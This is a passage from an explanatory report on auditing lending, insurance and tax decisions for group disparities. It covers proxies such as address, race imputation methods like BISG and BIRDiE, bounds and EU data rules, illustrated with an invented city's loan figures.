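The hardest case is a fairer model that is slightly less accurate, for example if the second model were correct for 840 applicants instead of 850. Sharma notes that some researchers and lenders consider such a model unacceptable because it fails to meet the "business objective". Whether the model is accepted then depends largely on who defines that objective, since a lender that refuses to lose any accuracy can reject almost every alternative.

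## How do proxies complicate a test of statistical parity?

A lender can treat everyone in a neighbourhood alike and still approve one group much less often than another. Suppose the lender in the invented city approves 40% of applicants in North and 80% in South, regardless of group, and the auditor has a reliable record of each applicant's group.

| District | Approvals in group A | Approvals in group B | Approval rate |
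|---|---|---|---|
| North | 72 of 180 | 28 of 70 | 40% |
| South | 96 of 120 | 504 of 630 | 80% |
| City | 168 of 300 (56%) | 532 of 700 (76%) | 70% |

The lender fails a test of statistical parity because it approves 56% of group A and 76% of group B, a gap of 20 percentage points. It passes a test of conditional statistical parity with district as the legitimate factor, because the gap within each district is zero. Both figures are correct, because the first measures how the lender's policy affects the two groups as a whole and the second compares neighbours, who have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to.

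The whole gap comes from where people live. With two districts and equal treatment within each, it is the index of dissimilarity multiplied by the difference between the districts' approval rates:

gap = 0.50 × (80 − 40) = 20 points

If the city were as segregated as Milwaukee, with an index of 0.75, the same policy would produce a gap of 30 points. The gap within each district would still be zero.

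Group A's approval rate is 74% of group B's, so the lender also fails the four-fifths rule. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, warn that failing the rule does not establish discrimination in law. They consider the rule a crude test that flags some practices that need no further scrutiny and misses others that do.

### Should the auditor control for neighbourhood?

The table could instead divide applicants by payment record rather than district, with the 250 in the first row having missed a payment last year and the 750 in the second having missed none. The numbers would stay the same, but most people would now think the lender had a good reason to approve applicants in the second row more often. An auditor who reported only the 20-point gap would make the lender look more unfair than it was. This error, called omitted-variable bias, comes from leaving a legitimate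 factor out of the comparison.

The opposite error is included-variable bias. If district is unrelated to repayment, the lender has no good reason to favour South, and an auditor who controls for district hides the disparity that this preference causes. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact*, note that this second error is less well known. An auditor cannot tell from the table which error they are about to make, because the numbers are identical in both cases.

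A later version of their work, *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, illustrates included-variable bias with *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. The company required a high-school diploma for promotion, and Black employees were less likely to have one. In the illustration, nobody without a diploma is promoted, and the chance for everyone else rises with experience from 0 to 100%. If 70% of white and 30% of Black employees have a diploma, and the two groups have the same distribution of experience, the company promotes 35% of white and 15% of Black employees. The gap averages 20 percentage points among employees with the same experience, but it disappears if they also have the same diploma status. The Court saw little connection between the diploma and doing the job well, so the relevant comparison is between employees with the same experience, whether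 or not they have a diploma.

A similar problem arises in the audit of DUO's student grant checks. Comparing students within the same risk band helps in studying the caseworkers' choices. But DUO calculated the bands partly from how far students lived from their parents, so this comparison leaves out any disadvantage that the formula itself created.

Controlling for neighbourhood also works worst where segregation is most severe. If all of group A lived in North and all of group B in South, the lender's policy would produce a gap of 40 points. An auditor who controlled for district could not compare the groups, because no district would contain both. Controlling for very small areas causes the same problem, since many streets in a segregated city have residents from only one group.

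### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, propose a standard measure for European discrimination cases. It starts from the people who received each outcome instead of from each group's approval rate. For people who share some attribute R, such as living in North, it compares two proportions:

A_R = members of the protected group among those with the favourable outcome ÷ everyone with the favourable outcome

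D_R = members of the protected group among those with the unfavourable outcome ÷ everyone with the unfavourable outcome

A conditional demographic disparity exists if D_R is greater than A_R. In the invented city as a whole, members of A make up 24% of the people the lender approves and 44% of those it rejects. In North they make up 72% of both groups, and in South 16% of both, so the disparity disappears once the auditor conditions on district. The auditor therefore faces the same dilemma as before.

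It does improve on a test that European courts have sometimes used implicitly, which Wachter and colleagues call negative dominance. Under that test, the protected group must make up more than half of the disadvantaged people and less than half of the advantaged ones. This worked fairly well in early sex discrimination cases, because women were about half of the population, but it gives minorities much less protection. Group A makes up only 44% of the people the lender rejects, so the lender would pass. It would pass even if it rejected every member of A, as long as it also rejected 300 of the 700 members of B.

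Wachter and colleagues demonstrate their measure on well-known admissions data from the University of California, Berkeley. Across six departments, women made up 32% of admitted applicants and 46% of rejected ones. Women had applied more often than men to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. To account for this, the researchers calculated the proportions for each department and averaged them, giving more weight to departments with more applicants. In these weighted averages, women made up 42% of admitted applicants and 40% of rejected ones, a small difference in their favour.

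An average can hide differences that point in opposite directions. In the same data, one department admitted 82% of its female applicants and 62% of its male ones, while another admitted 24% of women and 28% of men. But if every department is tested separately, some will show a gap by chance. Wachter and colleagues recommend testing a group of people on its own only if there was already good reason to suspect bias there.

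Conditioning on department seems reasonable at Berkeley because applicants chose their departments and each department made its own decisions. The case for conditioning on district is weaker because people's choice of where to live is limited by what they can afford and what landlords and lenders allow, and because in this example the lender itself decides to treat the districts differently.

Wachter and colleagues want courts to decide case by case which factors to condition on and how large a disparity is acceptable. They fear that otherwise the companies that build and run these systems will settle both questions by default. They also stress that the measure cannot show whether a disparity is illegal or justified.

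Researchers without access to a court or an expert have to choose the conditioning factors themselves. Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, applied the measure to three public datasets. They conditioned on prior convictions for reoffending, education for income, and grades for admission to law school, and acknowledged that these choices were arbitrary. As a guide, they looked for factors that correlate with both the protected attribute and the outcome, since a strong correlation with both could indicate a legitimate explanation.

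Using correlations to choose factors that might explain a gap is risky when proxies are present. A proxy that influences decisions correlates with both the protected attribute and the decisions, so district would be an excellent candidate for explaining the gap in the invented city. The correlations identify factors that could account for a gap, but someone still has to judge whether a factor is a good reason for it.

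### Comparing people with the same risk

Jung and colleagues try to avoid choosing factors one by one. Many decisions have a measurable purpose, such as lending to people who will repay. An auditor can therefore estimate how each person scores on that purpose and compare people with the same estimate. Their method, risk-adjusted regression, has three steps:

1. Use all the available information to estimate each person's risk μ, such as the probability of default. Only cases with a known outcome can train this model.
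2. Estimate how the decision depends on a person's group c and risk μ alone:
   P(decision) = logit⁻¹(θ_c + g(μ))
3. Test how far the result could change if the risk estimates were wrong.

The function logit⁻¹ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and g describes how decisions change with risk. The difference between two groups' values of θ measures the disparity between their members at equal risk. Researchers usually convert this difference into an odds ratio, where 1 means no disparity.

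In the invented city, suppose that half the members of each group in each district have a 5% risk of default and the other half have a 25% risk. The lender ignores individual risk and decides by district. At either level of risk, it approves 56% of A and 76% of B, so the full gap remains and the odds of approval are 2.5 times as high for B. Now suppose instead that everyone in North has a 25% risk and everyone in South a 5% risk. People with equal risk then live in the same district, so the gap between groups at equal risk is zero. An auditor who compares people with equal risk doesn't have to decide whether district is a legitimate factor, because district counts only to the extent that it predicts default.

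Jung and colleagues tested the method on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk someone they have stopped only if they suspect that the person has a weapon. They frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The table shows how the odds of being frisked compared with those for white people under different controls.

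| What the researchers controlled for | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Every factor recorded before the frisk | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Estimated risk of carrying a weapon | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Controlling for every recorded factor makes most of the racial disparity in frisks disappear. One of those factors, "furtive movements", correlated with race but was a poor predictor of weapons. Controlling for it treats such movements as a good reason to frisk someone. Controlling only for risk makes the disparity larger than it was without controls, because the white people whom officers stopped were more likely to have a weapon (an estimated 2.7%, compared with 1.5% of Black and 1.7% of Hispanic people).

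Real data can't be used to check which of these figures is right, so the researchers generated ten million artificial stops in which race had no direct effect on the decision to frisk. Because they knew everyone's true risk, they could calculate the true disparity, which was 1.6 for Black and 1.7 for Hispanic people. The regression with every factor found almost no disparity, while risk-adjusted regression came very close to the true values.

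The location controls in the last row were the police precinct and the type of place, such as public housing. Police might argue that frequent frisks deter crime in dangerous areas even if few people there have weapons. If that justifies the frisks, location belongs in the comparison. But Jung and colleagues warn that adding such factors can bring back included-variable bias, so the drop from 1.9 to 1.6 for Hispanic people doesn't necessarily mean that location justified part of the disparity.

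The later version divides the city's 76 precincts into three categories by the racial make-up of the people police stopped there. The estimated disparities were similar in all three, but less robust in the precincts where almost everyone stopped was non-white. An average error of 0.7 percentage points in the estimated risks there could have reversed the result, though that would be a large error when only about 1.7% of people carry a weapon.

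A single odds ratio also hides how the disparity varied with risk. Officers frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than equally low-risk Black people, but the reverse was true among high-risk people. Whether Black or Hispanic people fared worse overall depends on how the auditor averages across risk levels.

A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its estimates for applicants it usually rejects rely on a few unusual approvals. Its records can also be biased. If it charged higher interest in North and more people there defaulted as a result, those defaults would raise a risk model's estimates for applicants from North and appear to justify rejecting them. The method is most persuasive when the purpose of a decision is clear and the organisation's own conduct has little effect on the outcome.

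### Car insurance with and without neighbourhood controls

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) give a recent example from insurance in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. They matched about 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had reported their own race, to published car insurance prices in 100 ZIP codes. They assigned each voter the average monthly price for their ZIP code, age group and sex. The prices were for a driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord. The table shows how much more each group would pay per month than white voters.

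| Group | No controls | Age and sex | Age, sex and neighbourhood conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $2.55 | $1.74 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $1.49 | $1.08 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.40 | $1.18 |

The neighbourhood conditions were each ZIP code's median family income, poverty rate and unemployment rate. Adding them removed about a third of the remaining gap between Black and white voters. Age and sex made a much bigger difference for Hispanic voters, perhaps because they are younger on average and young drivers pay more.

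Working out how much of the gap insurers can justify would require data on claims. Poverty and unemployment do not measure how many accidents happen in an area, so controlling for them doesn't show that the $1.74 is unjustified or that the other 81 cents are justified. If the researchers had controlled for ZIP code, age and sex, the gap would have been exactly zero, because nothing else affects the prices in their data. It would have been zero even if insurers had overcharged every mainly Black ZIP code in the state.

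Every price in the audit also assumes good credit and the same car. As Xin and colleagues explain, this excludes any racial difference that arises through creditworthiness, driving behaviour or choice of vehicle. The gaps in what people pay could therefore be larger or smaller than those the audit measures.

### Statistical parity and proxy discrimination can come apart

A gap between groups doesn't prove that an insurer is guessing anyone's group. Suppose that an insured person costs €200 a year in North and €100 in South, whatever their group, and that the insurer charges exactly those amounts. The average prices are:

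Group A: 0.60 × €200 + 0.40 × €100 = €160

Group B: 0.10 × €200 + 0.90 × €100 = €110

The insurer fails a test of statistical parity by €50. But an insurer that knew everyone's group would charge the same prices, so the district does not act as a proxy for group membership.

Lindholm and colleagues use separate measures for the two problems. Their measure of demographic unfairness is the share of the variation in prices π that group membership G accounts for:

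UF = Var(E[π | G]) / Var(π)

In this example it is 525/1,875, or 0.28. Their measure of proxy discrimination is 0. Removing the 20-point gap in loan approvals or the €50 gap in prices may still be worthwhile, but an auditor who found only such a gap could not accuse the company of using district as a stand-in for race.

The opposite can happen too. Suppose members of A cost €200 in North and €256 in South, while members of B cost €100 and €156. Living in South therefore adds €56 for everyone, and belonging to A adds €100. An insurer that knows only the district would charge the average cost there:

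North: 0.72 × €200 + 0.28 × €100 = €172

South: 0.16 × €256 + 0.84 × €156 = €172

Everyone pays the same, so statistical parity holds perfectly. But the insurer reached that price by implicitly treating people in North as more likely to belong to A, which happened to cancel out the lower costs there. If it had used the citywide mix of groups in both districts, people in North would have paid €130 and people in South €186. Lindholm and colleagues' measure would not detect this, because they assume that a uniform price cannot discriminate. An auditor would have to examine the cost estimates behind the price to find the problem.

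### Audits of socioeconomic status

Income is usually a candidate for a control in an audit for racial disparities, but it is part of the attribute under test in an audit for disparities by socioeconomic status. Socioeconomic audits have some basis in European human rights law. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues quote, lists "social origin" and "property" among its grounds of discrimination.

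Suppose an auditor compares applicants who earn less than €25,000 with those who earn more. A test of conditional statistical parity with income as the legitimate factor would then have no pairs to compare, because no applicant in one group has the same income as an applicant in the other. Every lender would pass, including one that rejected all the poorer applicants.

Income also matters to whether someone can repay, so ignoring it would be unreasonable. One solution is to control for a narrower factor, such as the share of a person's income that the loan payments would take. Suppose the lender approves 90% of applicants who would pay less than a fifth of their income and 30% of everyone else. If a third of the poorer applicants and five-sixths of the richer ones would pay less than a fifth, the lender approves 50% of the poorer and 80% of the richer applicants. The difference in payment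 share accounts for the entire 30-point gap. Controlling for payment share, unlike controlling for income, still allows a comparison between a poor person who wants a small loan and a rich person who wants a large one.

The auditor could also define socioeconomic status by something other than current income, such as parents' occupation, and then compare people who earn the same. That would show whether the lender favours people from wealthier families, but not whether it treats poor people fairly. Alternatively, the auditor could use risk-adjusted regression, which adjusts for income only to the extent that income predicts default. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* compared a model's recall across income groups for US consumer loans. This method does not require controlling for income, but it measures the model's errors, not who gets a loan.

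Education and neighbourhood, which often serve as controls in audits for race or sex, require the same care. Comparing only people from equally deprived areas removes much of the difference between rich and poor before the audit begins. In an audit of DUO, controlling for type of education would hide the extra points for vocational students that Amnesty objected to.

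## What happens when the auditor must guess group membership from the address?

An auditor who guesses people's group membership from their addresses can measure a gap twice as large as the real one, or only about half as large. Whether the error inflates or shrinks the gap depends on why the gap exists, which is usually what the auditor is trying to find out.

### Why auditors lack group data

US mortgage lenders have to record applicants' race. Chen and colleagues explain that for most other loans, lenders can only invite applicants to state their race, and only for compliance checks. US health plans can ask new members about their race, but not existing members. People may also refuse to answer. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* that some job applicants withhold their gender because they fear discrimination.

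The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in principle forbids organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data, such as data revealing ethnic origin, religion or health. Income, education and sex are not special categories, so only the ordinary data protection rules apply to an audit by socioeconomic status.

The EU AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias. Originally this was Article 10(5), which covered only the providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the organisations that develop them or have them developed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted that paragraph and inserted a broader Article 4a, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Providers may now process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary and they meet six conditions:

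- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect people's identities.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The provider deletes the data after correcting the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- The provider's records explain why nothing else would have worked.

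Article 4a extends the exception to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to the providers and users of other AI systems, if the suspected bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. It does not oblige them to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have that duty, but for uses such as credit scoring it now starts on 2 December 2027, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

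The exception is of limited help to outside auditors. It names providers and users, and the ban on sharing the data could stop a company from giving that data to anyone else.

An auditor who guesses ethnicity from a postcode may still be subject to the rules on sensitive data. Papageorgiou (2024) argues in *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act* that a postcode becomes sensitive data when someone uses it to infer ethnicity, because the EU's Court of Justice treats information that indirectly reveals a sensitive trait as sensitive. On this view the guess is also sensitive, even if it is wrong. Some legal scholars would count a postcode as sensitive only if the inference is reliable. An auditor with a poor method would then face fewer restrictions than one with a good method.

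### How BISG and BIFSG work

American auditors often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). By Bayes' rule, the probability that someone with surname s in area g belongs to group r is proportional to:

P(r) × P(s, g | r)

The last term would require a table of surnames by race for every neighbourhood. BISG avoids this by assuming that surname and area are independent within each group:

P(s, g | r) = P(s | r) × P(g | r)

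US census tables show what share of the people with each surname belong to each group. That share, P(r | s), is proportional to P(r) × P(s | r), so the formula becomes:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

The sum in the denominator runs over all groups and makes the probabilities add up to 1. BIFSG also uses the first name f, multiplying each term by P(f | r). It assumes that first name, surname and area are independent of one another within each group.

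Suppose a surname in the invented city is four times as common in A as in B. Without an address, someone with this name has a 63% probability of belonging to A. North holds 60% of A and 10% of B, so for someone who lives there:

0.63 × 0.60 / (0.63 × 0.60 + 0.37 × 0.10) = 0.91

The probability that the person belongs to group A is 91% in North and 43% in South. If the person's first name is half as common in A as in B, BIFSG lowers the North figure to 84%.

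Relatives often live near each other and share a surname, which violates the independence assumption. If every member of A with this surname lived in South, everyone in North with the name would belong to B, yet BISG would still give each of them a 91% probability of belonging to A. Broad categories cause a similar problem. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) points out that an Asian American called Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States, but finds that BISG's probabilities are generally accurate in practice.

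The formulas also need a table of surnames by group, which many countries lack. *ℓBISG* (2026) replaces this table with lists of names for each group. This method performed as well as standard BISG on voter records from Florida and North Carolina, and the paper also uses it to predict religious sect in Lebanon.

### The same guess can exaggerate a gap or hide it

An auditor still has to use these probabilities to estimate the gap between groups. The simplest way is to label each person as a member of a group when their probability of belonging to it exceeds a threshold such as 50%. An auditor in the invented city who had only addresses would label everyone in North as A and everyone in South as B.

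Consider two lenders that both approve 56% of A and 76% of B. One decides by district, approving 40% of applicants in North and 80% in South. The auditor compares the two districts and reports a gap of 40 points, although the true gap is 20. The other lender decides by group alone, so the approval rates in the two districts are:

North: 0.72 × 56% + 0.28 × 76% = 61.6%

South: 0.16 × 56% + 0.84 × 76% = 72.8%

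The auditor now reports a gap of only 11.2 points, so the lender that openly discriminates by group looks much fairer than the one that treats neighbours alike.

Chen and colleagues proved conditions under which labelling exaggerates a gap. It does so if both of the following hold and at least one of the differences is greater than zero:

- Among people with the same label, members of the disadvantaged group do at least as well as members of the advantaged group.
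- Members of the advantaged group do at least as well in areas typical of their group as elsewhere, and members of the disadvantaged group do at least as badly in areas typical of theirs.

If all these differences have the opposite sign or are zero, labelling understates the gap. The lender that decides by district treats neighbours equally but favours South, so the auditor's figure is too high. The lender that decides by group treats members of A worse than their neighbours and ignores where people live, so the figure is too low. Real lenders may show both patterns, and whether the figure is too high or too low then depends on which is stronger.

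The auditor can avoid hard labels by weighting each person by their probability of belonging to a group. An applicant from North would count as 0.72 of a member of A and 0.28 of a member of B. The estimated approval rate for group r is:

Σ P(r | area) × Y / Σ P(r | area)

Here Y is 1 for an approved applicant and 0 for a rejected one, and the sums run over all applicants.

| The lender decides by | True gap | Gap from labels | Gap from weighting |
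|---|---|---|---|
| District | 20 points | 40 points | 20 points |
| Group | 20 points | 11.2 points | 5.6 points |

Weighting gives the exact approval gap when neighbours from different groups have the same chance of approval. When members of A are approved less often than their neighbours from other groups, weighting understates the gap because it assigns everyone in a district the same probability of belonging to A. It is therefore least reliable for measuring direct discrimination between neighbours.

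McCartan and colleagues note that weighting can work well for auditing an algorithm if the probabilities take account of every input the algorithm uses. Two people with identical inputs get the same decision whatever their race. But a loan model normally uses income and debts, which a standard BISG estimate ignores.

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which they knew the applicants' race. They guessed race using only the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract. Labels exaggerated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weighting understated them.

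The result also depended on the threshold. Raising it from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63% and exaggerated the gaps further. A low threshold gave better results only because two opposite errors happened to offset each other more, so it would not necessarily work elsewhere. In the invented city, an auditor using an 80% threshold would label nobody as A, because even in North the probability of being A is only 72%.

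An auditor who uses a weak proxy can miss most of a gap between groups. In the American survey data from Moss and colleagues, the share of adults with above-median household incomes was only 24 percentage points higher in richer census tracts than in others. If a lender's decisions depended only on whether an applicant's income was above the median, an auditor who labelled people by tract would measure about 24% of the true gap. A small measured gap would therefore be poor evidence that the lender treats poorer applicants well.

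US regulators have relied on guessed race in major cases. Xin and colleagues describe a series of car-loan cases from 2013 to 2016, beginning with Ally Bank. Chen and colleagues report that BISG supported a $98 million fine against one large lender. Critics objected that the method exaggerated disparities, and a 2015 report by Republican congressional staff called it "junk science" in its title. The method can exaggerate disparities, as the example of the lender that decides by district shows, but it could also have protected lenders by hiding discrimination.

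### A test on 1.85 million voters

In their North Carolina car insurance study, Xin and colleagues measured these errors by comparing an audit based on the 1.85 million voters' reported race with one based on guesses. To make the guesses, they used BIFSG and gave each voter the most probable label. The table is a confusion matrix, which shows how people in each reported group were distributed across the labels.

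| Reported race | Voters | Labelled white | Labelled Black | Labelled Hispanic | Labelled Asian | Labelled other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,238,168 | 91% | 7% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Black | 433,825 | 32% | 65% | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Hispanic | 93,774 | 13% | 4% | 79% | 0% | 3% |
| Asian | 31,452 | 21% | 6% | 3% | 57% | 13% |
| Other | 54,639 | 41% | 21% | 13% | 12% | 13% |

Overall, 81% of the labels were correct, but this average is high largely because a large majority of the voters were white. Almost a third of Black voters were labelled white. Of the people labelled Black, 74% had reported that they were Black and 22% that they were white.

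The next table shows how much more each group would pay per month for insurance than white voters would. The middle column isolates the effect of mixing people from different groups under the same label, and the last column compares groups by their labels.

| Group | Reported race | Mixing alone | Guessed race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
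| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Other | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

To calculate the effect of mixing, the researchers replaced each voter's price with the average for their reported race and then compared these averages by label. If β is the average price in each reported group k, the average for label j is:

Σ (share of people with label j who reported group k) × β for group k

People labelled Black then pay $2.08 more than the average white voter. The true figure for Black voters is $2.66, and the estimate is lower mainly because many people labelled Black are white. People labelled white pay $0.37 more than the average white voter, largely because they include 140,072 Black voters, so the gap between the two labelled groups is $1.71.

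Xin and colleagues prove that mixing always reduces the overall variation between groups if the mistakes between each pair of groups balance. They describe the mistakes between Black and white voters as comparatively balanced. This overstates the balance, since only 82,036 white voters were labelled "Black", but the gap still shrank.

Guessed race still gave a larger gap for Black voters than reported race did. Mixing removed 94 cents of the true gap, but mistakes linked to location added $1.71. BIFSG uses the address, so it is more likely to label a Black voter "white" in a mainly white ZIP code than in a mainly Black one. Prices tended to be higher where more Black voters lived, so the people labelled "Black" lived disproportionately in expensive places.

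The two lenders in the invented city show the same effects. Mixing alone reduces the 20-point gap to 11.2 points in both cases. There is no further error with the lender that decides by group, but with the lender that decides by district, location adds 28.8 points and brings the measured gap to 40.

To check this explanation, Xin and colleagues compared mistakes across the 100 ZIP codes. For every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had above the number expected from the overall average, the number labelled Black minus the true number rose by about 22. (The paper defines this difference with the opposite sign, but its totals imply this reading.) Accounting for local income, poverty and unemployment lowered the figure only to 18. The mistakes not explained by local racial make-up were also associated with price differences not explained by race, although with only 100 ZIP codes the evidence for Black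 voters was weak.

Even after controlling for other factors, guessed race still gave a larger gap between Black and white voters than reported race did. With age and sex included, the gap was $2.55 by reported race and $3.26 by guessed race. Adding neighbourhood conditions reduced these figures to $1.74 and $2.27. But for Hispanic and Asian voters, the two audits then differed by at most six cents.

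The prices in this study depend only on ZIP code, age and sex, so the insurers resemble the lender that decides by district. If Black drivers actually paid more than their white neighbours, an audit using guessed race could understate the gap.

### Insurance tests in Colorado and New York

Two US states have considered guessed race for routine testing by insurers. Colorado passed a law in 2021, SB21-169, that prohibits insurers from using external consumer data or models in ways that unfairly discriminate. In September 2023 its insurance regulator published a draft test for life insurance, which insurers would have to carry out every year:

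1. Select outcomes such as approvals and premiums.
2. Estimate each applicant's race or ethnicity with BIFSG.
3. Use regression to compare outcomes by guessed race, controlling for policy type, amount insured, age, gender and tobacco use.
4. If a gap is statistically significant and exceeds a set size, test individual variables to find the cause.

Errors in the guesses matter because the last step applies a size limit to the measured gap. Both lenders in the invented city have a true gap of 20 points in approval rates. If the limit were 15 points, the district-based lender would face further tests because its measured gap is 40, while the lender that decides by group would pass with a measured gap of 11.2.

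In June 2024 the American Council of Life Insurers, a trade association, proposed an alternative that would allow other approved methods of guessing race and more freedom in choosing controls. It would also control for the model's own output, so the test would measure only gaps that the output did not explain. That would make discrimination by the model itself much harder to detect. Colorado's quantitative test was still a draft when Xin and colleagues described it in March 2026.

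In Circular Letter No. 7 (July 2024), New York's insurance regulator encourages insurers to measure whether their models have disproportionate adverse effects. It does not prescribe a method or expect insurers to collect extra data on protected groups for this purpose. They can use data they already have or infer group membership with "accepted statistical methodologies", so they have more discretion than under Colorado's draft. BIFSG would probably qualify as an accepted method, but that does not guarantee that the measured gap will be close to the true one.

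### Reporting a range

An auditor can report every gap that is consistent with the data instead of a single figure. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, calculate such ranges using limits called the Fréchet–Hoeffding inequalities. Suppose a district has n applicants, a of them in group A, and the lender approves k applicants. The number of approved members of A must lie between:

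max(0, a + k − n) and min(a, k)

If the lender in the invented city decides by district, it approves 100 of the 250 applicants in North, where 180 belong to A. At least 30 of those approved must belong to A, because only 70 applicants belong to B, and all 100 could. In South, the lender approves 600 of 750 applicants, who could include anywhere from none to all of the 120 members of A. The approval rate for A across the city is therefore between 10% and 73%, and B's advantage is between −5 and 86 percentage points.

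The true gap of 20 lies in this range, but the auditor cannot be certain which group the lender favours. More informative proxies narrow the range. If an area or a surname identified everyone's group with certainty, the upper and lower limits would be equal.

Extra assumptions can narrow the range further. Suppose members of A do no better than their neighbours, and people within each group do no better in areas with more members of A. The weighted estimate then gives the smallest possible gap, and a regression gives the largest. The regression uses the difference between districts to predict the gap between an area with only members of A and one with only members of B. If the lender decides by district, North's approval rate is 40 points lower and its share of A is 56 percentage points higher, so the predicted gap is 40/0.56, or 71 points. The auditor can then report a gap of 20 to 71 points.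 If the lender decides by group, the range is 5.6 to 20. Both ranges are wide, but they show that B has the advantage if the assumptions hold.

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, used bounds to study the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax authority. The IRS neither records taxpayers' race nor uses it to select returns for audit. Stanford HAI (2023) reports that the researchers analysed more than 148 million returns and about 780,000 audits for tax year 2014, and estimated race from names and small census areas.

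The IRS audited Black taxpayers at an estimated 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Procedurally Taxing's *Racial Disparities in IRS Audits* puts the difference at 0.81 to 1.24 percentage points. The size of the disparity is quite uncertain, but even the low estimates are large.

The disparity also existed among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers. The Washington Times (2023) reports that Black taxpayers made 21% of these claims but faced 43% of the audits. If both figures refer to claimants of the credit, a Black claimant was about 2.8 times as likely to be audited as a non-Black claimant.

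Elzayn and colleagues attribute much of this disparity to a policy choice. The IRS prioritized finding people who had overclaimed refundable credits over finding the largest amounts of unpaid tax. If the selection algorithm targeted total underreported tax instead, with the same number of audits of people claiming the credit, a smaller share of the audited taxpayers would be Black. The IRS would also detect more underreporting, although the average audit would cost more because more audits would examine business income. The researchers identified this possible remedy without knowing any individual taxpayer's race.

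### Using surnames to separate the groups

McCartan and colleagues developed a method called Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), which produces a single estimate. It assumes that surname doesn't affect the outcome among people of the same race in the same area. Differences in outcome between surnames must then reflect the different racial mix of the people who have them:

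P(Y = 1 | g, s) = Σ P(Y = 1 | r, g) × P(r | g, s)

The auditor can observe the left side, and BISG supplies the last term. Only the outcome for each group in each area is unknown, and the auditor can solve for it with enough surnames.

Suppose 90% of people with one surname in North belong to A, compared with 40% of people with another. The lender approves 58% of applicants with the first surname and 68% of those with the second. If a and b are its approval rates for the two groups in North:

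0.9a + 0.1b = 58%

0.4a + 0.6b = 68%

The solution is 56% for A and 76% for B. If the lender instead approved 40% of people with either surname, both groups would have a 40% approval rate. The method can therefore distinguish a lender that decides by group from one that decides by district, which an auditor with only addresses cannot do. In practice, few people in an area may share a surname, so BIRDiE uses a statistical model that combines information from many names and places.

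McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on North Carolina voters' party registration. The true share of registered Democrats was 54.6 percentage points higher among Black voters than among white voters. The standard weighted estimate of this gap was 24.1 points, while the estimate from their preferred version of BIRDiE was 48.5.

The assumption about surnames fails if the decision-maker discriminates by name, as when an employer rejects applicants with foreign-sounding surnames. It can also fail if outcomes differ between nationalities that the data combine into one racial group. BIRDiE is therefore better suited to auditing a model that never receives names than to auditing a hiring manager who reads them. Improving the probabilities would not make weighting equally reliable, because even with perfectly calibrated probabilities, an auditor cannot tell which of two neighbours, the member of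 A or the other, the lender rejected.

### Linking decisions to official records

The most direct remedy is to obtain real group data without giving them to the organisation under audit. Xin and colleagues recommend considering trusted intermediaries, an idea the UK government has also examined. An intermediary could link an insurer's decisions to demographic records in a secure system and return only the results. Statistics Netherlands played a similar role for DUO's auditors by supplying counts by origin.

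Linking records through an intermediary avoids the errors of guessing, but the linked records must cover the right people and use suitable categories. If the intermediary returns only totals, the auditor must also decide in advance which groups and controls to compare. In the EU, the parties would need a legal basis for linking the records, and it is unclear whether a company relying on the Article 4a exception could send special-category data to an intermediary, because the article bans access by others. A statistics office that already holds the data under its own legal powers could avoid part of this problem, because the company would send only its decisions and would never receive anyone's ethnicity.

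## How do proxies complicate a test of counterfactual fairness?

To test counterfactual fairness, an auditor compares each applicant with a version of the same person who belongs to the other group. If the lender uses addresses, the result can depend on whether the auditor assumes that version would have lived somewhere else.

### The definition

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines counterfactual fairness using a causal model, which describes how a person's characteristics come about. The model contains the protected attribute A, the person's other recorded features X, and background factors U, which neither A nor X affects. Each feature has an equation that shows how its causes determine it, and a causal graph has an arrow from each cause to the feature it affects.

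A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if the following holds for every person with features x and attribute a, every possible result y and every other value a′ of the attribute:

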